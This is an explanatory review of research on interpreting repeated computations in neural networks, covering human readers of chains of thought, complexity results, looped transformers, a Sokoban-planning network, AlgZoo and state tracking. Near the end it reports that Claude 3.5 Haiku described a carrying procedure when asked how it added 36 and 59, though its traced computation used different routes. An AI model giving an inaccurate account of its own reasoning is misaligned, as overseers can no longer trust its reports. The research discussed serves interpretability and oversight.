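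Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Taking longer over a question didn't help, and neither did a technical background or experience with AI. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants gave the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time. Scores were much higher for DeepSeek-R1 (38%) than for Qwen-3 (21%), so the difficulty depends partly on the model.

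In one example, a model working on a question about a runner wrote, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Readers might trace this to an earlier sentence that gives the same distance, but the sentence that mattered in the test was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. The distance also appeared in the original question, so the model could still find it after the researchers deleted the earlier sentence. Deleting one sentence at a time can't reveal a dependence on information that appears twice. The low scores are still good evidence that readers can't reconstruct how a model came to write its text, though a reader could fail this test and still check all the arithmetic correctly.

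In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants looking for mistakes in chains of thought described them as too long, repetitive and poorly organised, and had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or branched off. Several checked the result against a web search or their own knowledge instead. *ReTrace* (Felder and Miller, 2025) converted reasoning texts into interactive diagrams, which people in a controlled study understood more accurately than the raw text and with less perceived effort. The number of steps is therefore only part of the difficulty. Developers can also pass long texts to an AI monitor that doesn't have a human reader's limits.

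### Exact questions about a decision

A computer can carry out millions of operations without error, but some questions about a model take too much computation even for a computer to answer. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposed ranking types of model by how much computation such questions require. The paper considered models that take a list of yes-or-no features and return 1 or 0.

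One question asks for the smallest change to the input that would flip the output. Another asks for the smallest sufficient reason, a set of features whose values settle the output whatever the others are. Take a model with three features that returns 1 when

3a + 2b + c ≥ 4

For the input a = b = c = 1, the total is 6. Changing a to 0 lowers the total to 3 and flips the output, so the smallest change that flips the output is one feature. If a and b stay at 1, the total is at least 5 whatever c is, so a and b together are a sufficient reason for the output. No single feature is sufficient. For parity, the smallest change is always one digit, and the only sufficient reason is the entire string.

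Barceló and colleagues compared three types of model. Linear models add up weighted features. Multilayer networks consist of layers with ReLU activations. Decision diagrams work like decision trees, except that paths can merge and no path can test the same feature twice.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features flip the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
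| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this particular set a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing features give 1? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe there is none. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still. For example, even after correctly guessing the smallest sufficient reason for a multilayer network's output, a computer must still confirm that no setting of the other features changes that output.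 #P-complete problems involve counting solutions and are also believed to be very hard, although a computer can approximate the count efficiently for linear models.

The easy cases are easy because the computer can work with local pieces. In a linear model, it ranks the features by how strongly each supports the current output and changes the strongest ones first. In a decision diagram, it starts from the answers and works backwards, recording at each question the fewest changes that lead to the opposite answer:

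m(u) = min(m(v), 1 + m(w))

Here u is a question, v is the next node for the feature's actual value, and w is the next node if that value changes. An endpoint with the opposite answer has m = 0, and one with the same answer has m = ∞. The value of m at the first question is the size of the smallest change that produces the opposite answer.

Decision diagrams also connect these results to iterated models. A decision tree for the parity of eight digits needs 255 questions. A diagram needs only 15, one for the first digit and two for each of the other seven, because paths can merge whenever the parity so far is the same. This diagram is the parity loop written out step by step. Any loop that reads each digit once and carries b bits of memory gives a diagram with at most 2^b questions per digit, so finding the smallest change takes little computation when the memory is small. Ten bits give at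 most 1,024 questions per digit, but 100 bits could give more than 10³⁰. For a loop that carries a long vector, there is no such guarantee, even if its rule is simple.

The rankings also differ from what people find easy. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, decision trees were the easiest models to run by hand. But finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for trees, while it takes polynomial time for linear models, which people found harder. The questions along a tree's path always give a sufficient reason, but a much shorter one may exist, and finding it can require searching the rest of the tree.

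### Shallow and deep networks

The questions are already hard for networks with a few layers, so these categories don't separate shallow networks from deep ones. To compare depths, Barceló and colleagues used parameterised complexity. They treated one quantity, here the number of changes k, as small and examined how the computation required depends on it.

With 64 features, a computer can test every way of changing exactly one of them in 64 runs of the model. Changing exactly five takes about 7.6 million runs, and changing ten takes about 150 billion. For k changes among n features, the number of runs grows roughly as n^k for fixed k. Some NP-complete problems have faster algorithms that confine the exponential growth to a factor depending only on k, but others probably don't. Theorists sort the second group into a hierarchy of classes, each believed to be strictly harder than the one below.

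Barceló and colleagues proved that, for networks with 3t + 3 layers, the smallest-change question is at least as hard as level t of one such ladder and no harder than level 3t + 7. The question is therefore no harder than level 10 for networks with 6 layers (t = 1) and at least as hard as level 11 for networks with 36 layers (t = 11). If the levels really are distinct, the question is harder for the deeper networks. The proof covers networks whose weights have few digits relative to the number of units.

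The theorem compares all networks of one depth with all networks of another, rather than two networks that compute the same function, so it doesn't show that few complex steps are easier to explain than many simple ones. A shallow network may have to be far larger than a deep one to compute the same function, and answering a question about a network takes more computation as its size grows. The deep networks in the theorem can also have different weights in every layer. A network that repeats one block is a special case, so the lower bound on difficulty doesn't automatically apply to it.

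### One decision or every decision

The questions so far concern a single input. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) studies versions of these questions that cover all inputs. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the output for every input, so the other features never affect it.

In the three-feature example, a and b are enough to explain the output for the input 1, 1, 1. But c decides the output when a = 1 and b = 0, so the smallest global set contains all three features. For linear models, the global set is harder to compute. A computer can find the smallest set for one input in polynomial time, while the global version is coNP-complete. A feature with a small weight matters only if some combination of the others brings the total close enough to the threshold, and there may be exponentially many combinations to check.

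For decision trees and neural networks, Bassan and colleagues found the reverse. In a decision tree, the global version takes polynomial time, while the version for one input is NP-complete because an input can have an enormous number of minimal explanations and the computer has to find the smallest. There is only one minimal global set, so a computer can find it by starting with all the features and discarding, in any order, each one that never matters.

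A global set is still a long way from the algorithm because, like input attribution, it leaves out how the model combines the features.

### What worst-case results leave open

All these results describe the hardest models of each type. An NP-completeness result means that, under the usual assumptions, no method answers the question quickly for every network. The proofs use networks built to encode known hard problems, and training may never produce similar networks. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation and suggest looking for the properties that make particular models hard to interpret in practice.

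A polynomial result also does not guarantee that an explanation is practical to compute. The time needed is polynomial in the size of the model, so a decision tree with a billion questions can take a long time to analyse even though decision trees count as easy. And all four questions require exact answers, when an analyst might be satisfied with a fairly small change that flips the output or a reason that holds for nearly all inputs.

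A multilayer network that computes parity exactly belongs to the hard category, yet anyone who knows what it computes can give the smallest change to any input that changes the output, without searching. The same knowledge would make formal verification, a proof that a property holds for all inputs, much easier. Someone who has only the weights must first recover the algorithm from them.

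## Reverse-engineering small networks that repeat one block

A network that repeats one block gives an analyst fewer distinct parts to explain. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) compares a looped transformer that runs four layers eight times with an untied one, whose 32 layers each have their own weights. Both have an effective depth of 32, but the looped model has 3.22 million parameters and the untied model 25.72 million. If the block also does the same job in every iteration, one description of it and an invariant like the parity loop's could explain the whole computation.

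A network that repeats one block uses the same weights at every iteration, but their effect depends on the state they act on, so different iterations can do different things. Researchers have therefore looked inside small networks of this kind to see what each iteration does, mainly by studying where the state settles and by copying states from one run into another.

### Fixed points and the directions around them

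We can write one step of a repeated network as h(t+1) = F(h(t), x), where h(t) is the state after t steps and x is the input, which we hold constant. A fixed point is a state h* that the step leaves unchanged, so F(h*, x) = h*.

Take a state that consists of one number, with the rule h → 0.5h + 1. Starting from 0, the state becomes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, towards 2. Solving h = 0.5h + 1 gives the fixed point, h = 2, without running the loop at all. Subtracting 2 from each side of the rule gives

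h(t+1) − 2 = 0.5 × (h(t) − 2)

The distance to the fixed point halves at every step. This one sentence describes every step from every starting value, which is the simplification that repetition seems to offer.

The state of a real network contains many numbers, and F is rarely linear. Close to a fixed point, though, a smooth function is nearly linear:

h(t+1) − h* ≈ J (h(t) − h*)

The matrix J records how much each number in the new state changes when we nudge each number in the old one. Along certain directions, called eigenvectors, J only multiplies the deviation by a factor λ, the eigenvalue. With λ = 0.5, about 0.1% of a deviation remains after ten steps. With λ = 0.9, 35% remains, and with λ = 1 it persists indefinitely. If λ is larger than 1, the deviation grows. An analyst can therefore use the eigenvalues to tell which information the network retains (directions with λ close to 1)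 and which it loses. Finding approximate fixed points is a core tool of *Reverse Engineering Neural Networks (RENN)*, a software package listed on Ecosyste.ms.

The parity loop's fixed points depend on its input. If the next digit is always 0, both values of the memory are fixed points, which is how the loop retains its stored value. If the next digit is always 1, there is no fixed point, and the memory flips at every step.

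### What a settled state hides

A fixed point describes where a computation ends up, but the interesting work may happen earlier. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* that once the state has reached a fixed point, skipping an iteration changes nothing and all further iterations look alike, whatever the network did to get there.

They then trained 64 looped transformers to perfect accuracy on two tasks, running parity and adding one to a binary number. On longer inputs, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. Yet in all 50 models with enough solved examples to test, skipping one iteration never made a correct answer wrong. No measure of similarity between iterations predicted which models would be accurate on longer inputs.

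Zhang and colleagues instead recorded the iteration at which each part of the answer reached its final value. If that number stays the same for longer inputs, the network uses a shortcut, as the parity table does. If it grows with the logarithm of the length, the network works like the tree, and if it grows in proportion to the length, the network works like the loop. The method needs only the model's outputs after each iteration. But an answer can become readable after the network has computed it, so Zhang and colleagues checked the results by patching.

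### Patching across iterations

Activation patching replaces an internal value with one from another run to test whether it affects the output. In a repeated network, the analyst chooses an iteration as well as a place in the state:

1. Run the network on one input, the donor, and save its state after iteration t.
2. Run it on a second input, the receiver, and stop after the same iteration.
3. Overwrite all or part of the receiver's state with the donor's.
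4. Run the remaining iterations and compare the answer with the two original answers.

After four digits of the input 10110110, the parity loop's memory is 1. At the same point in the donor input, eight zeros, it is 0. If we copy that 0 into the first run and continue, the remaining digits 0110 leave it unchanged, and the loop returns 0 instead of 1. The later steps evidently depend on the memory bit.

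In an untied network, we could also test what one step does by editing its weights to disable it. Looping one block reduces the number of parts but rules out this test, because every iteration uses the same weights and an edit affects them all. Zhang and colleagues altered the weights that seemed most important to a chosen group of iterations and found that those iterations were damaged no more than the others.

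### A looped and an untied network on the same task

Sesodia and colleagues gave their models a task in which every intermediate result has a known correct value. The prompt lists, in shuffled order, the links of a closed chain of 16 numbered nodes, then gives a starting node and a number of hops from 1 to 15. If 3 leads to 11, 11 to 6, 6 to 2 and 2 to 9, then four hops from node 3 end at node 9. Training never supplied a question's intermediate nodes as labels.

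The looped model was easier to train, but the size of its advantage depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. The table shows how many of five training runs, each with a different random start, solved the task for every number of hops.

| Learning rate | Looped: 4 layers, 8 iterations | Untied: 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
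| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

Both designs can do the task in the middle row, so it allows a fair comparison of their internals. Sesodia and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify a particular node from the model's internal vector. On four-hop questions, the nodes became readable one after another in the looped model, usually a few layers apart. In the three untied runs they probed, almost nothing was readable before layer 25, and then all the nodes became readable within a few layers. In one of those runs, the third node became readable only after the answer.

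An analyst who wants to watch the intermediate results would clearly prefer the looped model, but a model without repetition can produce them too. When Sesodia and colleagues also trained the untied model to make predictions from layers 8, 16 and 24, two of five runs solved the task at the highest learning rate. In those two runs, the intermediate nodes also appeared in steps, though less evenly.

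It's less clear that each iteration does the same job. On eight-hop questions, two of three runs with 16 iterations of a two-layer block made about one hop per iteration. In the other run, hops 2 to 7 never became readable, although the model answered 99% of questions correctly. A four-layer block with eight iterations took about two iterations to make the first hop and later made two hops in one iteration. An eight-layer block with four iterations made several hops in each.

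The patching results are also mixed. When donor and receiver shared a chain but started from different nodes, the four-layer model switched completely to the donor's answer, from the second iteration onwards in two runs and after the sixth in a third. So the later iterations use the state. In a harder test, the donor and receiver had different chains. If the loop stored only the current node and looked up the next link, it would continue from the donor's node along the receiver's chain. The model did this more often than chance (about 6%) in only one of five runs, and in that run at most 19% of the time.

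That result is evidence against the simplest invariant, that after t iterations the state holds the node t hops along and nothing else that matters. Sesodia and colleagues explain the order in which intermediate results appear in most runs, and show that the answer depends on the state. They don't identify which weights look up a link.

### How training sets the size of each step

Zhang and colleagues found a more regular pattern in tasks that extend running parity to a larger state. The input is a list of rearrangements of four or five objects, and at every position the model must output the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. Four objects can be rearranged in 24 ways, so the running state has 24 possible values, compared with two for parity.

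In every model that learned the task for four objects, correct answers spread from the beginning of the list at a steady speed. The number of iterations during training largely determined that speed.

| Iterations in training, for a list of n items | Positions solved per iteration |
|---|---|
| 2n | 0.51 |
| n | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4.00 |

A developer may therefore be able to get simpler steps by allowing more of them. Zhang and colleagues call the pattern a budget law but claim only an empirical regularity, because they didn't search for faster solutions that would have been just as easy to train. All the tasks were artificial, and the models had at most about 25 million parameters. For parity, the speed never fell below about one position per iteration, however many iterations the training allowed, presumably because combining two bits takes so little computation.

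Patching confirmed that this moving boundary is part of the computation. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position, errors appeared only there and at later positions the model had not yet solved.

But models with the same kind of boundary stored their results differently. In one, corrupting the result at a solved position caused lasting damage only 2% of the time, because the next iteration repaired it. In three others, it caused lasting damage 95% to 99% of the time. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) studied thousands of recurrent networks and likewise found that networks with equal performance can have very different internal solutions. An explanation of one network may therefore fail for another with the same design and accuracy.

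None of this is an exact invariant. On a standard running-parity benchmark, Zhang and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 32 digits. Two of four runs solved every 64-digit string and at least 96% of the 128-digit strings, but neither solved any with 256 digits. The other two runs already failed at 64 digits. Extra iterations could also reduce accuracy. Some models that combined rearrangements of four objects got 97% of positions right on 32-item lists after 16 iterations, but only 78% after 48, so the correct answer can't have been a stable fixed point for these models.

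### One set of weights, several jobs

A fixed rule can do different things at different steps if the state includes something that works like a switch. Suppose the state is a number v and a switch k. When k is 0, the rule adds 1 to v, and when k is 1, it doubles v. Either way, it then flips k. Starting from v = 3 and k = 0, v becomes 4, 8, 9 and 18. Someone who looked only at v would think that two different rules were alternating.

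Neural networks can easily implement such switches. Because a ReLU sets negative totals to zero, a change in the state can turn whole groups of connections on or off. Sesodia and colleagues' looped models also receive an explicit switch, a learned vector that differs for each iteration. It doesn't seem necessary, since three of four runs solved the task without it.

An analyst who counts only the weights will therefore underestimate the work. A full explanation has to cover each job the block can do and the conditions under which it does that job. A useful invariant would have to include those conditions, just as any invariant for the example above must include k.

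### A network that plans in Sokoban

The most detailed explanation of a repeated network that performs a difficult task is of one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 1.29 million parameters by reinforcement learning. Its three layers run three times before every move, and the network carries its state from one move to the next.

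They used linear probes to predict which way the boxes would later move from each square, with more than 90% accuracy up to 50 moves ahead. To test whether the network used this information, they edited its state to change the predicted direction. The box moved in the new direction 49% of the time. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure was 82.5%. The plan became longer and more accurate as the network ran, and six extra rounds before the first move raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%. Bush and colleagues, who worked on the same type of network at the same time, also found a plan that affected its moves, and suggested that the network searches from both ends of a path.

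Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then looked for that algorithm in the weights. The network's state consists of 96 grids, called channels, each laid out like the board. In many of them, a high value on a square has a direct meaning, such as "a box on this square will go right". Small sets of weights called kernels update each square from its neighbours, and the same kernels apply to every square in every round. They build a plan roughly as follows:

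- Kernels that read the picture of the board mark the first few squares of possible paths next to the boxes and targets.
- Extension kernels lengthen each path. A "right" mark on one square adds a "right" mark to the next square along, and other kernels work backwards from the targets. Weaker kernels turn corners, so the network goes straight where it can.
- Walls produce negative values. The same extension kernels spread these back along the path and erase it, which lets an alternative emerge.
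- Where two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Here repetition clearly does simplify the explanation. One small pattern of weights accounts for the growth of a path on any square and in any round. The explanation also led to a successful prediction. Training used only 10 × 10 boards, but when the researchers multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, the network could hold longer paths together and solved a 40 × 40 level. (They also had to replace its output stage, which only fits the original board.)

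Taufeeque and colleagues measured how much of the network they had explained. They identified 59 channels that store paths. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Some of that gap arises because there are more path channels, but erasing the carried-over information in a random 37 of them still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. Editing a channel according to its label changed the next move as intended about 99% of the time for channels that select the move, 86% for those that plan box movements and 53% for those that plan the player's movements.

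Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels, and their other labels are only approximate. They used a linear model to predict each channel's values from the board and the network's future moves. The correlation was 0.66 for box-movement channels but 0.48 for channels that combine several directions, not much better than the 0.40 for unlabeled channels. They consider these figures lower bounds because the linear model ignores features such as rejected plans, but they claim only to have partly reverse-engineered the network.

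This success also depended partly on the layout of the state, not just repetition. The state has the same layout as the board, so researchers could compare a channel with the level and see what it represented. They can't make that comparison in a looped language model, because its state has no such layout.

### Iteration heads in chains of thought

A chain of thought is also a repeated computation, with written tokens as the state. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) designed a circuit for such computations by hand, then checked whether training produced it. Their transformer had two layers, one attention head per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. It learned to write out every intermediate state on tasks including parity and copying, for inputs of up to 32 items.

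Suppose the model has read 10110110 and an end-of-input marker at position 9, and has written the first three running parities, 1, 1 and 0. The latest one is at position 12. To produce the fourth:

1. The first attention head finds the marker and retrieves its position, 9.
2. The first MLP works out which digit comes next: 12 − 9 + 1 = 4.
3. The second attention head fetches the fourth digit, which is 1.
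4. The second MLP combines that digit with the latest parity, 0, and outputs 1.

Cabannes and colleagues call this mechanism an iteration head. In the trained models, the first head attended almost entirely to the marker and the second to the correct digit. For inputs of a given length, these attention patterns hardly changed from one string to another.

Only the last operation depends on the task, since the other three fetch the next item. Cabannes and colleagues tested this by training a model to copy its input and then retraining only the second MLP on parity. The retrained model reached 100% accuracy. Explaining this model comes close to explaining a single step, because the same description of fetching applies at every position and the rule for parity has four cases.

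The evidence covers where the model attends and which part has to change to give it a new task. It doesn't include a calculation of the MLPs' behaviour from their weights. The learned circuit also varied when the vectors were too small to hold all the information separately. The training data included every intermediate state, which fixed the size of the model's steps.

### AlgZoo and the limits of a short rule

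The strongest counter-evidence comes from much smaller networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, published a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters and invited others to explain them. In ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), the best-studied models are recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. They repeat one rule:

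h(t+1) = ReLU(W_hh h(t) + W_hi x(t))

After the last number, a third matrix turns the state into a score for each position.

ARC's standard for explaining a model requires an estimate of the model's accuracy derived from its weights, without running the model on samples. ARC measures, in bits, the surprises that the explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. A yes-or-no fact about the weights that we had no reason to expect counts as one bit. ARC claims full understanding if the total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights.

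| Parameters | State size | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How far ARC got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | full understanding |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less full understanding |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | partial |

For the smallest model, ARC checked each region of inputs within which the network is linear. The explanation took about 40 bits and predicted the error rate, roughly 1 in 13,000. For the 32-parameter model, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to limit the number of checks.

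The 432-parameter model does contain an invariant. Two of its 16 units, which we can call a and b, follow approximately these rules when the next number is x:

a → ReLU(a + b)  
b → ReLU(x − a − b)

Both a and b start at 0. For the inputs 0.3, 1.2 and 0.7, the pair (a, b) becomes (0, 0.3), then (0.3, 0.9), then (1.2, 0). The sums are 0.3, 1.2 and 1.2, each the largest number so far. To see why this always holds, suppose a + b equals the current maximum M and the next input is x. Then a becomes M, and b becomes x − M if x is larger than M and 0 otherwise, so the new sum is the larger of x and M. Like the parity proof, this proof covers lists of any length, though the sum stays at 0 if every number is negative.

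ARC found related meanings for three more units, such as the largest number excluding one recent item. Most of the other 11 are densely connected to one another, and ARC couldn't give them similar descriptions. The rules above are only approximate, and repetition can magnify small errors. If the stored maximum kept 99% of its value at each step, it would lose almost 9% over the nine steps that follow the first number. ARC didn't track such errors in its analysis.

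Checking every case doesn't work here either. Each of the 16 units can be on or off at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns, although many can't occur. The repeated rule contains only 16 × 16 + 16 = 272 numbers, but applying it repeatedly can make the number of linear regions grow exponentially with the number of steps.

ARC used leave-one-out maximums to hand-build a network that gets 99% of lists right. But that network needs 22 units, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained model's 16 units to them. So ARC has approximate descriptions of 5 of the 16 units and no adequate estimate of the model's accuracy. The explanations of the Sokoban network, the looped transformers and the iteration heads don't provide such an estimate for their models either. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the 432-parameter model's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as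 by testing it on random lists.

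## What changes when a network does many steps at once

ARC had difficulty with its 432-parameter network partly because the computation was long, and a small error at one step can affect every later one. A network that replaces a long sequence of steps with a few parallel ones gives an analyst a shorter computation to follow. But its intermediate values may differ from those a step-by-step method would produce, and it may be reliable only on inputs that resemble its training data.

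### Combining updates before knowing the state

Many step-by-step tasks consist of keeping track of a state. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, describe such tasks as semiautomata. A semiautomaton has a finite set of states and a rule δ that gives the next state from the current state and the next input:

q_t = δ(q_(t−1), σ_t)

A recurrent network can apply δ once for each of T inputs. A transformer could use one layer per input, but it usually has far fewer layers than inputs. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T. A lookup table of every input sequence would qualify, so they focus on shortcuts whose width grows only polynomially.

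The main idea is to combine the updates before knowing which state they apply to. Suppose a token sits on a strip of three squares, and each input moves it one square left (L) or right (R) if there is room. R sends squares 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 3 and 3, while L sends them to 1, 1 and 2. For the input R, L, L, R, the network can work in two rounds:

- In the first round, it combines neighbouring moves. R then L sends squares 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 2 and 2, and L then R sends them to 2, 2 and 3.
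- In the second, it combines those two results, which sends all three squares to 2.

The token therefore ends on square 2 wherever it starts. Each round doubles the number of moves covered, so ten rounds cover 1,024 moves. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate T steps of any semiautomaton this way with a number of layers proportional to log T.

Every value this method computes is the combined effect of one stretch of inputs, and this invariant is exact. These values are harder to recognise than states. A five-state machine has only five states, but a stretch of inputs can map old states to new ones in up to 5⁵ = 3,125 ways. An analyst who looks for the current state in the early layers may not find it, because the network hasn't computed it yet.

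### When a fixed number of layers is enough

Some tasks need even fewer layers. To find the day of the week after a series of jumps forward, we can add up all the jumps and take the remainder after dividing by 7, without working out the days in between. One attention layer can add up numbers from many positions at once, and the MLP after it can take the remainder. A memory that keeps the last value written to it is also easy, since attention can look up the latest write directly.

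The Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965 breaks semiautomata into simple parts, much as factorisation breaks whole numbers into primes. In solvable semiautomata, every part is either a counter that cycles like the days of the week or a memory like the one just described. Liu and colleagues used this to show that a transformer can simulate any solvable semiautomaton with a number of layers that depends on the number of states but not on T. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives a matching description from logic. The solvable tasks are those definable in first-order logic extended with statements about remainders.

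The general construction needs a width that grows exponentially or faster with the number of states. The theorem also doesn't provide a practical way to find the parts. Particular tasks can have much smaller solutions. For the strip of squares, a slightly modified transformer needs only two layers, however long the strip is. It finds the last time the token reached an end, because earlier moves no longer matter. Liu and colleagues found attention heads in a trained model that located these moments.

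The rearrangements of five objects form a group that is not solvable in the algebraic sense. For tasks such as tracking five objects under arbitrary rearrangements, a network of polynomial width needs more layers as the input length T grows, unless two complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different turn out to be the same. A number of layers proportional to log T is enough.

### Where learned shortcuts fail

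To test whether training finds the shortcuts that provably exist, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every task, at least one model got more than 99% of states right on new sequences of the same kind. These figures come from the best of 20 runs, and training was unstable.

The models did worse on less familiar inputs. On the parity task, half the digits in training were ones, and accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from half. Liu and colleagues suspected that the models counted the ones and then converted the count to odd or even. They found that accuracy dropped at counts that were rare or absent in training. A random string of 100 digits has between 35 and 65 ones more than 99% of the time, so a network can memorise the right answer for each common count without learning the general rule.

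Longer strings also caused errors. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, made no errors in any of these tests, and neither did transformers that learned to write out each intermediate state and attend mainly to recent tokens.

The network in this example computes a count that the step-by-step method never uses, and the network is reliable only for counts that training covered well. An analyst who discovers that the network is counting can predict which strings will cause errors, while tests on typical strings would miss the problem. But Liu and colleagues managed to interpret only a few simple models.

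### Width against steps

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, worked out how large a network has to be if it skips all intermediate results. Their networks receive k elements of a group and must output the combined operation. A group is a set of reversible operations that can be combined, such as the turns of a dial with ten positions.

The shallowest network they study has a single hidden layer. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and raises the total to the power k. The useful part of the result is the product of all k inputs, but the power also produces unwanted terms, which other units have to cancel. For two numbers,

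z₁z₂ = ((z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)²) / 4

With 3 and 5, this gives (64 − 4) / 4 = 15. Multiplying k numbers this way takes one unit for each of the 2^k combinations of plus and minus signs. For a dial with n positions, the number of hidden units in the full solution is

(k + 1) × 2^(k−1) × ⌊n/2⌋

where ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n, rounded down. The deeper networks combine only two elements at a time, so they avoid this growth. The table compares them for a dial with ten positions.

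| Turns to combine | Hidden units with one hidden layer | Combining steps in a recurrent network | Levels in a multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 200 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 5,760 | 7 | 3 |
| 16 | 2,785,280 | 15 | 4 |

Marchetti and colleagues proved that exponential growth is unavoidable in general for the network with one hidden layer. In 2,205 training runs, the widths at which such networks learned the task perfectly were consistent with the formula. Narrower networks often found partial solutions that performed well.

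The recurrent network keeps the same width however many turns it combines, and applying its output weights after any step gives the running result. In the multilayer network, each level holds the combined effects of neighbouring stretches, as in the token example. The network with one hidden layer has the shortest path to trace but no partial results. Its units are hard to interpret individually because each unit's output contains unwanted terms that other units cancel.

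That network still has some structure. Under simplifying assumptions, Marchetti and colleagues showed that training learns one mathematical component of the group at a time, and that each unit specialises in one component. For the dial, the components are waves of different frequencies around the circle. This describes the network compactly to someone who knows the mathematics, but a person solving the task by hand would not work this way. The efficient recurrent and multilayer solutions were constructed by hand, and there is partial evidence that training finds the recurrent one.

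### How language models keep track of rearrangements

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tested which of these methods language models learn. They trained models, mostly a 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, on nearly the same task Zhang and colleagues gave their looped transformers, using lists of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects.

The paper used activation patching to trace how information moves through the layers. The test changes the first rearrangement in a list, then restores the original internal vectors for the first t positions at one layer. If restoring them has no effect, the relevant information has already moved to later positions. In a step-by-step method, the number of initial positions that can be restored without effect would grow by one per layer. In the trained models it grew exponentially, as we would expect if each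 layer combines the results from neighbouring segments of the list. Linear probes also found the correct final order for exponentially longer lists at deeper layers.

Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. They also found no evidence that models computed the whole answer in a fixed number of layers, although this is possible in theory for three objects.

Some models took a partial shortcut before combining stretches. Any rearrangement can be made by a series of swaps, and for a given rearrangement the number of swaps is always odd or always even. Early attention heads in these models picked out the odd rearrangements, so the model could compute whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. This rules out half the possible orders, or 60 of the 120 for five objects. These models generally handled longer lists less well, and they still got the odd-or-even part right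 at lengths where they got the full order wrong.

Two models that differed only in the order of their training examples could learn different methods. Li and colleagues could steer which method a model learned, for instance by first training it to predict only whether the total was odd or even. The tests can't prove that a model uses a particular method, because another mechanism could produce the same pattern.

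Recurrent designs may still have an advantage on such tasks. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) presented rearrangements as computer code that occasionally printed the state. Transformers failed on this task, while some linear recurrent networks, which update their state by a linear rule, did well.

### Two routes to 36 + 59

Adding 36 and 59 by columns takes two steps. First 6 + 9 = 15, so we write 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, which makes the answer 95. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, gives this answer directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how it does so. They approximated the model's MLPs with 30 million features, many of which respond to recognisable properties of the text, and mapped how these features influenced one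 another and the output.

They found two routes running side by side:

- One estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for a sum near 92.
- The other finds the last digit. Features for adding a number that ends in 9 activate a lookup feature for 6 + 9, which activates one for a sum that ends in 5.

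The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and neither route carries a 1. The estimate can be rough because any value from 91 to 99 would give the same answer.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the usual carrying procedure. They traced the computation for this conversation and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. An analyst therefore can't find out how the model adds by asking it.

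The 6 + 9 lookup feature is more general than a memorised answer to one sum. It was also active in a list of academic citations, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. They do not explain how the model recognises that such a text calls for addition.

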